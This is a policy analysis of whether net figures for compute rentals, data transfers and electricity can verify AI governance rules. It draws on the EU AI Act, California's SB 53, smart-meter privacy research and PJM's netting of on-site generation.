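Background information can matter more than meter readings. Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, divided an Irish home's half-hourly consumption into nine categories, such as cooking and lighting, and compared the results with estimates from the energy supplier's app. With the meter readings alone, their program's average error was 18.08%. Adding a short questionnaire about the home and its appliances reduced it to 3.17%. But the questionnaire without the meter gave an error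 of 3.34%, so the readings added very little.

That result came from a single home, and the results elsewhere were less clear. In a British building with 54 months of data, the questionnaire reduced the error only from 8.70% to 7.42%. In three other buildings it increased the error. The researchers attribute the larger errors partly to gaps in the measurements they checked against and partly to people who used their appliances unusually much or little.

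Very coarse readings can still reveal specific facts about what is being metered. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) used one week of consumption data to try to predict eight facts about Austrian households, including whether they had a sauna or a heat pump. They started with 15-minute readings from 1,208 households and summed them over increasingly long intervals, up to a single weekly total.

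Accuracy hardly changed as the interval between readings grew from 15 minutes to an hour, dropped for most of the facts between two hours and a day, and then levelled off up to seven days. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores for three of the facts (heat pumps, flats and large homes) fell from about 0.65 to about 0.36 as the intervals lengthened. The week's total still contained some information about the size of the home, but finding a swimming pool required more frequent readings. A customer would have gained almost no privacy by switching from 15-minute to hourly readings, or from daily to weekly ones.

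Pooling several customers' readings is another way to hide individual ones, and it has similar weaknesses. *Two Is Not Enough* found, using real consumption data, that even with 20 households in the total, an observer with 15-minute readings could identify a household with a 50% advantage over random guessing. The paper was testing a UK industry body's conclusion that adding two meters together was enough to protect privacy. A developer that combined its data centres in one report, or a group of developers that reported jointly, couldn't assume that the size of the pool alone would hide any one data centre or developer.

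### Choosing the interval

According to *DREAM* (2012), a proposal for private smart metering, readings at shorter intervals give a more accurate profile of the customer but weaken privacy. *Privacy and Customer Segmentation in the Smart Grid* (2014) notes that recording nothing would protect customers completely, but the utility needs readings to run the grid and is likely to perform worse with fewer of them.

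The interval can also matter in law. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided that a city utility carried out a search when it collected residents' consumption data every 15 minutes, but found the search reasonable. According to Smart Cities Dive, the judges cautioned that their decision depended partly on that interval.

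Businesses also have secrets to protect, and *Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Smart Electricity Metering Systems* (2018) names factories and data centres among those for which the privacy of meter readings is particularly critical. An AI developer would want a netting period long enough to blend its rentals, customers and schedules. The verifier would want one much shorter than the time it takes to break the rule, so that the developer couldn't offset a burst of forbidden activity before the figure came out. If a forbidden run takes three months and the developer's ordinary rental contracts also last three months, no period suits both the developer and the verifier.

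Even very short or very long intervals don't give a guarantee to the side they favour. Very short intervals favour the verifier, but it can still miss large flows that run in both directions at once, unless known capacities rule them out. Very long intervals favour the developer, but it is safe only as long as nobody learns much about either gross flow, and it can't control what its suppliers and customers disclose. A developer that wants secrecy regardless of what outsiders know would need a different kind of method, such as a cryptographic proof.

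## Whether AI compute can be netted

The calculations so far have treated chip-hours like kilowatt-hours, so that one rented out cancels one rented in. The net figure is meaningful only if renting out chips reduces what the rule limits, and under most rules on AI compute it doesn't.

### Why an operation can't be returned

A household that runs its oven in the evening can't get the electricity back. But it can send a kilowatt-hour to the grid the next day for a neighbour to use, and a power station somewhere then has to generate roughly one less. Over the two days, the household has added almost nothing to what the power stations supply. If the utility mainly wants to charge for that supply, the difference is a reasonable thing to bill. (It is a poor measure of how much the household relied on the grid, which is why Michigan stopped using it.)

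Training a model is different. Suppose a developer trains on rented chips and leases its own chips to a hospital. The hospital might otherwise have rented from someone else, so total computing may not increase. But the developer has still completed the full training run, and it keeps the weights when the rental ends. Leasing out more chips later won't make the model less capable.

Chip-hours are also less alike than kilowatt-hours. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, owns a data centre called Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, a competing AI developer, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips were apparently more useful to Anthropic than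 to SpaceX, so two companies that swap equal numbers of chip-hours may not gain equally.

### Three meanings of "net compute"

People could use the phrase "net compute" for at least three different calculations.

| Name used here | Calculation | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Net rentals | Chip-hours rented in minus chip-hours leased out | The developer had as much chip time as its own chips could supply |
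| Use net of credits | Compute used minus credits or allowances held | The developer's credits exactly covered its use |
| Unexplained use | Total compute used minus declared use | The declared jobs account for everything the chips did |

Net rentals are the closest equivalent to a household's meter reading, because chip time flows both to and from the developer, as electricity does with a house. They show how much chip time the developer gained or gave up overall by trading, but not what any chip did.

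Measuring compute use net of credits means subtracting permissions from an activity. A developer that used a lot of compute and bought many credits can therefore have the same net figure as one that used little and bought few.

Of the three, only unexplained use is relevant to hidden activity. Compute accounting is used to find this remainder, which is a balance rather than a netted flow. Whoever calculates it needs both totals, so it doesn't offer the secrecy that made netting attractive.

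### How the EU and California count training compute

The EU and California use training compute to decide which models bring extra duties for their developers, but neither caps it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The company that puts the model on the market must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

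Under Recital 111 of the Act, "cumulative" includes computing for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) turn this into a general rule that providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They give several examples of what to count and what to leave out.

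| Providers should count | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training existing weights that they merge into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new one learns to imitate |
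| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The right-hand column lists kinds of work that the Commission doesn't treat as part of building the model. None of them gives a provider credit for chips it leased to somebody else.

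The EU total also has no netting period. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and counts any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, so the total can only grow. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must track its compute use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notification gives the gross amount in FLOP, to two significant figures.

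The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has a higher threshold but counts compute in a similar way. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that builds on someone else's model must therefore count the compute already used to train it. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release one, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

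Politicians and experts have been arguing about the EU threshold since at least 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the Act during 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law. A higher threshold would exempt some models but would still apply to total compute rather than net compute.

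Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on redefining which companies SB 53 covers, according to a State Assembly analysis. The National Law Review gives the law's threshold as 10²⁶.

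### A large training run with zero net chip-hours

Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips and leases all of them out for 90 days. Over the same 90 days, it rents 50,000 equally fast chips from another company and trains one model on them. The lease and the rental are each 108 million chip-hours, so the developer's net rentals are zero.

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating the compute in a run like this:

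C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed that the training run achieves. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, the rented chips perform

50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

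These are ordinary assumptions. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%.

The run passes the EU threshold in less than six days and California's on the 58th day. By the end, it has used more than 15 times the EU threshold. The guidelines allow providers an error of up to 30% in their estimates, but even an estimate 30% lower would be above both thresholds. The operations on the leased-out chips count towards whatever models the tenants are training, and the developer can't deduct them from its own total.

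A developer that rented nothing and used its own chips only to answer customers' questions would also have net rentals of zero.

Credits wouldn't help the developer under either law. If it held credits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its net use would be below zero, but its model would still have been trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Unexplained use would be much more informative. At the speed and utilisation in the example, one chip-hour performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 69 million. If the developer's declared jobs accounted for 100 million of the 108 million chip-hours on the rented cluster, the remaining 8 million would be enough for a secret run above the EU threshold. The verifier would have to match about 94% of the cluster's time to declared work to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about 36% to rule out one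 of 10²⁶. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, propose this kind of compute accounting.

### Companies that rent in both directions

AI companies have ordinary reasons to lease out chips while renting others, even though this may look like a trick to defeat the meter. Their own chips may be in the wrong place or poorly connected, or they may have leased chips out before their own demand grew.

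Google is the clearest case because it sells cloud computing and also agreed in June 2026 to rent chips from SpaceX. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Verdict reports that the deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with other processors and memory. Running continuously, those chips would supply about 238 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If Google leased out the same number of chip-hours through its cloud business, its net rentals would be zero.

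*Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Meta is building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity, in competition with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta's shares rose 9% after the report, according to *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (Deutscher, 2026). Companies with spare capacity one month and a shortage another would then have a regular reason to both buy and sell compute.

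Other companies mostly trade in one direction. Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX because it was badly short of its own. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026), a commentary on the deals, cites as part of its evidence the limits that Anthropic had placed on subscribers at busy times of day. If Anthropic leases no chips to others, its net rentals equal its gross rentals and netting hides nothing. SpaceX is the supplier in these deals, and by November 2026 it was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

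The Google deal also shows how the other party can make a gross flow public. SpaceX disclosed the terms in a regulatory filing as it prepared to list its shares. If Google published its net rentals, anyone could subtract them from the 238 million chip-hours to get the minimum amount Google had leased out.

A regulator also can't measure the industry's compute by adding up companies' net rentals. Every chip-hour one company rents is leased out by another, so the total is zero however much training goes on. The regulator would have to count the chips instead.

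### Settling bills between companies

Netting works for payments. If two companies rent chips from each other, and one owes $50 million for the month while the other owes $44 million, a single payment of $6 million settles both bills. Both companies have the invoices, and neither has to infer from the payment how the other used the chips. A utility does something similar with a household's bill.

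Settlement would be easier if companies traded compute in standard units. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, argues that making compute a tradable commodity, as happened with oil, would unlock investment in AI. A standard contract would have to specify at least the chip type and the time of use. A chip-hour is worth more at a busy time of day than at night, and nobody can store an idle one for later. The two companies could net separately for each type and time, much as some utilities do for peak and off-peak electricity. A verifier could not tell from any of this what either company had trained.

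### Capping access to compute

Net rentals are more useful to a verifier if the rule limits how much compute a developer has available in total. Suppose the developer's own chips can supply K chip-hours in a quarter, and it rents in x and leases out y. The chip time left for its own use is

K + x − y = K + n

where n is its net rentals. Adding the same amount to both flows doesn't change the total, so the verifier doesn't need to know x or y. This remains true if the developer sublets chips that it has rented, because each of those chip-hours appears once on each side.

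In the opening case, the developer reports net rentals of 6 million chip-hours, and the cap is 10 million. If its own chips can supply 3 million, it had access to 9 million and complied, but if they can supply 9 million, it had access to 15 million and broke the cap. The net figure and the capacity of the developer's own chips are enough to check this kind of rule exactly, so the developer can keep both gross flows secret.

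A cap on access also limits the size of a training run, though only loosely. Ten million chip-hours are enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed and utilisation used above, which is more than the EU threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly seven quarters, even if the developer used its chips for nothing else. At perfect utilisation, which real training runs don't reach, it would take nearly three. A verifier could therefore rule out a run of that size for at least eight months without seeing any rental contracts, provided the developer started from scratch and its chips were no faster than those in the example.

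The verifier would still need a reliable figure for K, and a hidden data centre would make that figure too low. The verifier would also have to allow for differences between chips. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's older A100 chip and 989 trillion for the H100. A developer that leased out 50,000 A100s and rented 50,000 H100s would have net rentals of zero, but it would have swapped its A100s for chips with more than three times the peak speed. Weighting each chip-hour by the chip's peak speed would fix this, as long as somebody checked which chips were leased out and rented.

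A tenant that secretly works for the developer would be harder to deal with. The developer could lease its chips to a friendly company, which would train a model on them and hand over the weights. The lease would reduce the developer's apparent access to compute, even though the developer would get the model. The EU's count of training compute covers development on a provider's behalf, but in a net rental figure, this tenant would look like any other customer.

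### Tradable compute allowances

Some researchers have proposed emissions-style trading for compute, which would use the credit form of netting. In a cap-and-trade system, a regulator issues a limited number of allowances, which companies can buy and sell. A company complies if its net figure, emissions minus allowances, is zero or less.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computing that companies use to run their models for customers, but not for training. The aim is to make AI more efficient and reduce its emissions. One common method it describes is to give each company free allowances for a fixed fraction of its past use. The paper estimates that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer prompts. If the fraction were 90%, a company of that size would receive allowances for 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would have to cut its use by 10²⁶ FLOP or buy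 allowances from somebody else.

A household creates solar credits by generating power, but no company in a cap-and-trade system can create new allowances. Trading allowances doesn't raise the total, so the cap holds as long as the regulator has measured every company's gross use correctly. The net figure might hide a company's compute use from its competitors, but not from the regulator or whoever does the measuring for it.

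*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for large training runs, which are closer to what an AI safety agreement might cover. The regulator would cap the total compute for these runs over a given period and adjust how many permits each developer needs based on independent safety evaluations. For example, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model with permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of permits used would then show the run's size only if the multiplier was also public.

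Christoph argues that compute suits such a scheme because cloud providers already track use by the hour for billing. The regulator would enforce it with random audits and rising penalties, without trying to police every run as it happened. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for a large run, and that "compute is not harm".

Random audits may be enough to limit the industry's total compute, since a company caught exceeding its permits can pay a penalty and use less the following year. They are weaker protection against a single dangerous model, which the developer could finish before an audit found it.

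Trading creates another problem for that aim, because a developer can buy other companies' permits and use them all on one very large run without raising the total. If companies could also save unused permits, as households save credits, a developer that saved 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each of four years would have enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator could prevent such large runs by also limiting the compute used in each run, but it would then have to check the gross compute that went into every model.

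## Whether data transfers can be netted

An agreement on AI could restrict data as well as compute, for instance by forbidding a developer to send its model weights abroad or requiring it to keep a model inside a monitored data centre. Network equipment already counts the bytes that enter and leave a site, and subtracting one count from the other would give a net figure. That figure would be close to useless for checking either rule, because incoming data would reduce the net outflow without reversing the transfer of a model that had already left.

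### Why bytes don't cancel

A household no longer has the electricity it exports, but a computer that sends a file keeps the original, so both the sender and the recipient can use it. The recipient could later send the same bytes back and still keep a copy, so returning the data wouldn't undo the transfer.

Net data flow doesn't measure the change in what a site holds, either, and unlike a household's net reading, it doesn't correspond to anything else inside the building. Inflow minus outflow gives the change in the amount of water in a tank, but a data centre that receives 10 terabytes (TB) and sends 11 TB hasn't lost 1 TB. It may still have every file it sent, and it may have deleted most of what it received or computed a great deal of new data. A request of a few hundred bytes can also cause a server to send 1 TB, which is a trillion bytes.

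A rule on data usually depends on what the data is, which way it goes and who receives it. If the rule forbids model weights from leaving, the verifier cares about outgoing weights, and a terabyte of incoming video is irrelevant. If a developer has promised not to build on another company's model, the verifier cares about incoming weights. Subtracting incoming data from outgoing data mixes the direction the rule covers with one it doesn't.

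### A terabyte of weights

A net figure for data transfers can fail to show that a model's weights have left a data centre. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which fill a 1 TB file. The data centre that holds them normally receives 10 TB and sends 10 TB a day. One day it also sends out the weights and receives an extra 1 TB, perhaps of training data. It has then received 11 TB and sent 11 TB, so its net figure is zero, as on any other day.

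| Figure the verifier receives | Normal | With the weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net flow, any period | 0 | 0 | None |
| Outgoing, one day | 10 TB | 11 TB | 10% |
| Outgoing, 30 days | 300 TB | 301 TB | 0.3% |
| Outgoing, one year | 3,650 TB | 3,651 TB | 0.03% |

The outgoing count does change, but a real site doesn't send exactly 10 TB every day. Suppose its daily traffic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 TB. Honest traffic would then set off an alarm at 11 TB on about one day in 44, and the alarm would miss the weights on a day when the rest of the traffic was below average. Over 30 days, if each day varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 2.7 TB, so one extra terabyte would be impossible to pick out.

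Subtraction can make an anomaly easier to see. If most outgoing traffic consists of replies to incoming requests, the two counts rise and fall together, and the difference between them may vary less than either. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same variation in each direction, the daily net figure would have a standard deviation of 0.22 TB, so an extra terabyte going out, with nothing extra coming in, would stand out clearly.

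This could help a company's security team look for a thief who can't influence the incoming traffic, but it wouldn't help a verifier much, because the developer under inspection decides what its own site downloads.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic already controls outgoing data separately. In May 2025 it introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says these limits restrict how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the model weights. Security systems can block unusual flows that suggest someone is stealing the weights.

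The limits take advantage of the size of the file. If a file has S bytes and the limit is R bytes per second, sending the file takes at least

T = S / R

At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a 1 TB file takes about eleven and a half days to send. If the security team notices after one day, about 86 gigabytes (GB) have left, less than 9% of the file. Incoming traffic doesn't raise the limit. The limit also applies continuously, so the company doesn't have to wait for the end of a month to act.

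The figure of 1 megabyte per second is only an illustration, since Anthropic's full report on the safeguards gives no number. The report calls the bandwidth limits preliminary and more experimental than the company's other controls. It says the company may eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and presents the limits as a step in that direction.

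The bandwidth limits have remained in place since then. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The next report still listed them among ten controls, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The public version redacts the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic knows of weaknesses in the bandwidth limits.

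Anthropic has also moved closer to isolating its networks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to test how much such security would slow its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon.

These controls are meant to stop thieves, but the February report excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. An AI developer under inspection is in an even stronger position than such an insider, because it owns the network and can change the limit. To rely on such a limit, a verifier would need a device at the boundary that the developer couldn't adjust, and assurance that no other connection bypassed it.

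### How much an AI data centre normally sends

A limit on outgoing traffic can't be lower than what the site ordinarily has to send, which can be an enormous amount for a site that serves customers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimated this amount in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), while designing a device that would fingerprint all of a data centre's traffic for later checks.

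They assume a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Chatbots often send each token to the customer as soon as it is ready, wrapped in a small message with an identifier, a timestamp and the name of the model. This packaging takes up about 200 bytes, far more than the token itself. The cluster therefore sends

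100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second

or 40 GB per second. That is about 3,460 TB a day and 1,260 petabytes a year, where a petabyte is a thousand terabytes. The weights in the example are as big as 25 seconds of this traffic. They would raise the day's outgoing total by 0.03%, compared with 10% at the smaller site.

To find an upper limit, Cankaya and colleagues assumed that every chip is busy all year and that every token travels in its own message. A real site would probably send much less, though how much less depends partly on formatting. If a token is about four bytes of text, putting ten tokens in each message would reduce outgoing traffic by nearly 90% without changing the words customers receive. A verifier comparing traffic before and after this change might mistake it for the loss of most customers.

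Incoming traffic depends on what customers type and upload. The researchers expect outgoing traffic to be at least the same order of magnitude, because prompts don't need a separate package for each token. Even if customers send 20 tokens for every one they receive, they estimate that the site sends about ten times as much data as it receives. Their calculation seems to allow only one byte for each incoming token. At four bytes, the site would receive 16 GB per second and send 40 GB, a ratio of 2.5. Either way, the flows are far from balanced, and the net figure would change whenever customers uploaded longer documents or the developer reformatted its replies.

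For such a site, a single limit on all outgoing traffic would be of little use, because it would have to allow 40 GB per second, and a 1 TB file could leave in under half a minute. Limits are much more promising on connections that don't carry customers' answers, such as one between a store of weights and the outside, where the ordinary flow may be very small. Measuring volume alone can't reveal content disguised as ordinary traffic, however low the limit.

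### What European data centres report

European regulators already collect both gross flows. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database every year. The purpose is to rate the sustainability of data centres, so most of the report concerns energy and water, but it also includes four figures on data:

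- the total data that entered the computer rooms during the calendar year, in exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes);
- the total data that left them;
- the bandwidth available for incoming traffic, in gigabytes per second, averaged over the year;
- the bandwidth available for outgoing traffic, on the same basis.

Each data centre reports separately, even if several share a campus, so an operator can't combine a site that mostly sends with one that mostly receives. The bandwidth figures also set an upper limit on how much data could have passed in each direction. A site with an average outgoing bandwidth of 1 GB per second could have sent at most about 32 petabytes over the year.

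A verifier with access to these reports could see whether a site mainly sends or receives data and how its traffic has grown. It could also ask why a site that supposedly serves millions of customers sent almost nothing. But it couldn't detect the missing weights. The site in the example would normally report 0.003650 exabytes out, and 0.003651 in the year of the transfer, a difference that would disappear if the operator rounded to five decimal places.

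The report would also come very late. Operators have until 15 May to report on the previous calendar year, so a transfer on 2 January 2026 might not show up until May 2027. The regulation also lets operators take traffic figures from any "adequately reliable" source, including customers and telecoms companies, instead of measuring the traffic themselves. They must keep a record for at least ten years of the measurement points and devices they used, which would give an auditor a starting point.

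The EU protects commercial secrets here by restricting who can read the figures. The Commission sees every site's gross traffic, and a member state sees the figures for sites in its territory, but both must keep individual reports confidential. The public database contains only national and EU-wide totals and averages, none of which cover traffic.

Some site-level figures may still become public. EUDCA, the European data centre association, notes that the underlying EU directive requires member states to make operators publish information that includes data traffic. Public access therefore depends on how each country has put the directive into law. Judging by the European model, a developer under an AI agreement could give an inspector both gross flows without revealing them to its competitors, provided it trusted the inspector.

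### Counting people instead of bytes

A US Justice Department rule restricts deals that would give certain countries access to Americans' data in bulk. The restrictions depend on the amount of data, but that amount isn't measured in bytes (*Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, Federal Register, 2025). Pepperdine University's guidance to its staff lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies and people with specified ties to them.

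The threshold for "bulk" data depends on its type. CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205* (2025), a copy of the regulation's text, gives thresholds for genomes, biometrics and location. Pepperdine University's guidance includes health data, and the law firm Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* adds personal identifiers.

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
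| Biometric identifiers, such as face or retina scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

These thresholds have little to do with file size. If a name and a Social Security number take up 100 bytes, a list of 100,000 people is 10 megabytes. That is a millionth of what the site in the example sends every day, and no traffic count would reveal it. A terabyte of weather records could go to the same recipient without counting towards any of the thresholds. Under the definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.206* (2025), the thresholds apply whether or not the data is anonymised or encrypted.

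The count covers the preceding 12 months and adds up all transactions between the same American party and the same foreign party. Suppose a US laboratory gives a Chinese company the genomes of 60 people in November and of 60 others the following February. The count reaches 120 in February and passes the threshold, even though the total for each calendar year is only 60. If the Chinese company had sent 120 genomes in return, the count would still be 120, because the definition contains no deduction for data received.

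The rule also has a separate section on sales to buyers who might pass the data on to one of these countries. A limit on electricity wouldn't need a similar section, but a data buyer can give copies of the same file to any number of others.

Unlike a byte count, a count like this can be used to answer the legal question directly, but someone has to know what is in the files and whom they describe. The company can compile the total from its own records, but a verifier would have to inspect those records or trust them. Because the thresholds apply to each pair of parties, a total below a threshold doesn't show how much the company sent abroad altogether.

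A rule on model weights would work similarly, but with an even lower threshold. The verifier would want to know whether a complete copy had left, and the arrival of other models would not change the answer.

### When a ratio is enough

Internet companies compare incoming with outgoing traffic when they decide who should pay. Two of the many networks that make up the internet may connect directly so that their customers can reach each other, which is called peering. If the traffic is roughly balanced, they often carry each other's data for free. If one sends far more than it receives, the other may ask for payment because it has to carry the extra data across its own network.

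Suppose network A sends B 300 TB in a month and B sends A 200 TB, a ratio of 1.5. If their contract allows free exchange up to a ratio of 2, neither pays. If A sends 500 TB instead, the ratio rises to 2.5, and A may have to pay or renegotiate.

Netting data transfers works for payment because carrying a terabyte costs about the same whatever is in it. Both sides already know the gross flows, as do companies that settle bills for compute.

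The ratio would be 1.5 whether or not 1 TB of the 300 TB that A sent consisted of model weights. The ratio is enough for the network's accounting, but a verifier could not use it to detect the weights.

A ratio stays the same when both flows grow by the same *percentage*, whereas a net figure stays the same when they grow by the same *amount*. A developer might therefore think it safe to publish both. But if d is the excess of outgoing over incoming traffic and r is the ratio of outgoing to incoming, then

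incoming = d / (r − 1) and outgoing = rd / (r − 1)

unless the flows are equal. For network A, an excess of 100 TB and a ratio of 1.5 give 200 TB in and 300 TB out.

A rival may not need a published ratio if it can estimate one from how a service works. Suppose the large AI site receives 16 GB per second, sends 40, and publishes only the difference of 24. A rival that guesses from its own traffic that such services send 2.5 times as much as they receive can calculate that the site sends 40 GB per second. At 200 bytes per token, that is 200 million tokens per second, the site's entire output.

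## Electricity at AI data centres, where netting is already in use

Kilowatt-hours can offset one another, unlike bytes or training runs, and some official figures for AI data centres' electricity are already net. Grid operators subtract the power a data centre generates on site from the demand they charge for. AI companies subtract the clean power they bought elsewhere from the electricity they used during the year. Neither practice was designed to verify anything about AI, but both show how much of a large computing site's electricity use a net figure can hide from outsiders.

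### A 1,000 MW data centre that counts as 100 MW

Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and has a 900 MW generator beside it. While the generator runs at full output, the data centre needs only 100 MW from the grid. Under rules that date from 2004, PJM, the largest US grid operator, would count it as a 100 MW customer when calculating transmission charges. PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, according to its regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

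FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) explains the calculation. Transmission charges depend on how much power each customer uses when demand in its local zone reaches its peak for the year. A company supplying a customer that has its own generator may first subtract the generator's output. If L is the site's demand at the peak and G is the output that it uses itself, the charge depends on

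L − G = 1,000 − 900 = 100 MW

Power that the generator sells to another buyer in that hour doesn't count towards G.

Unlike household net metering, this rule compares two amounts of power at the same moment, so a surplus in April can't offset a peak in July. The result also depends on very few hours. If the generator ran only during the peak, the data centre would draw 1,000 MW from the grid for the rest of the year and still count as 100 MW.

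FERC approved the rule because it expected netting to encourage customers to run their own generators when power or transmission was scarce and prices were rising. It also held that customers should pay for their actual use of the grid, a principle that industrial companies later quoted to FERC.

### Why the other 900 MW dropped out of planning

If the 900 MW generator breaks down, the data centre can keep running at full power by drawing everything from the grid, and PJM has to supply it. The 2004 rules did not prevent this, and they set no limit on how much demand a customer could net. Yet PJM didn't fully count such customers when it planned transmission lines and arranged for enough power stations. Stanisz (2026), in *Overview of Considerations for PJM’s Anticipated Behind the Meter Generation Compliance*, a set of PJM slides, states that PJM buys no reserves for netted load. In the example,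 PJM would have planned for 100 MW and might suddenly have to supply 1,000 MW.

PJM told FERC that it had designed the netting rules for "substantially smaller loads (like a warehouse with solar panels)". If one warehouse's panels fail, the grid is little affected, and hundreds of small generators seldom fail together, but a single 900 MW failure is a serious event for any grid.

PJM's forecasts had the same gap. *PJM Moves to Redefine Behind-the-Meter Power for AI Data Centers*, an article on the trade site Data Center Frontier, cites testimony from late 2024 by PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, that load forecasts effectively excluded data centres behind generators. According to the article, PJM also might not be able to see some of these arrangements fully, depending on how it classified the generator.

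The omission became more expensive as power grew scarce. PJM pays generators to be available when needed. *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. At the higher price, 900 MW costs about $89 million a year. If the data centre nets out that demand, either other customers pay for the reserves or nobody buys them. The paper also cites forecasts that data centres in the region could need more than 50,000 MW by 2030. PJM expects 5,000 to 7,000 MW of new data-centre demand each year but only 2,000 to 3,000 MW of new supply.

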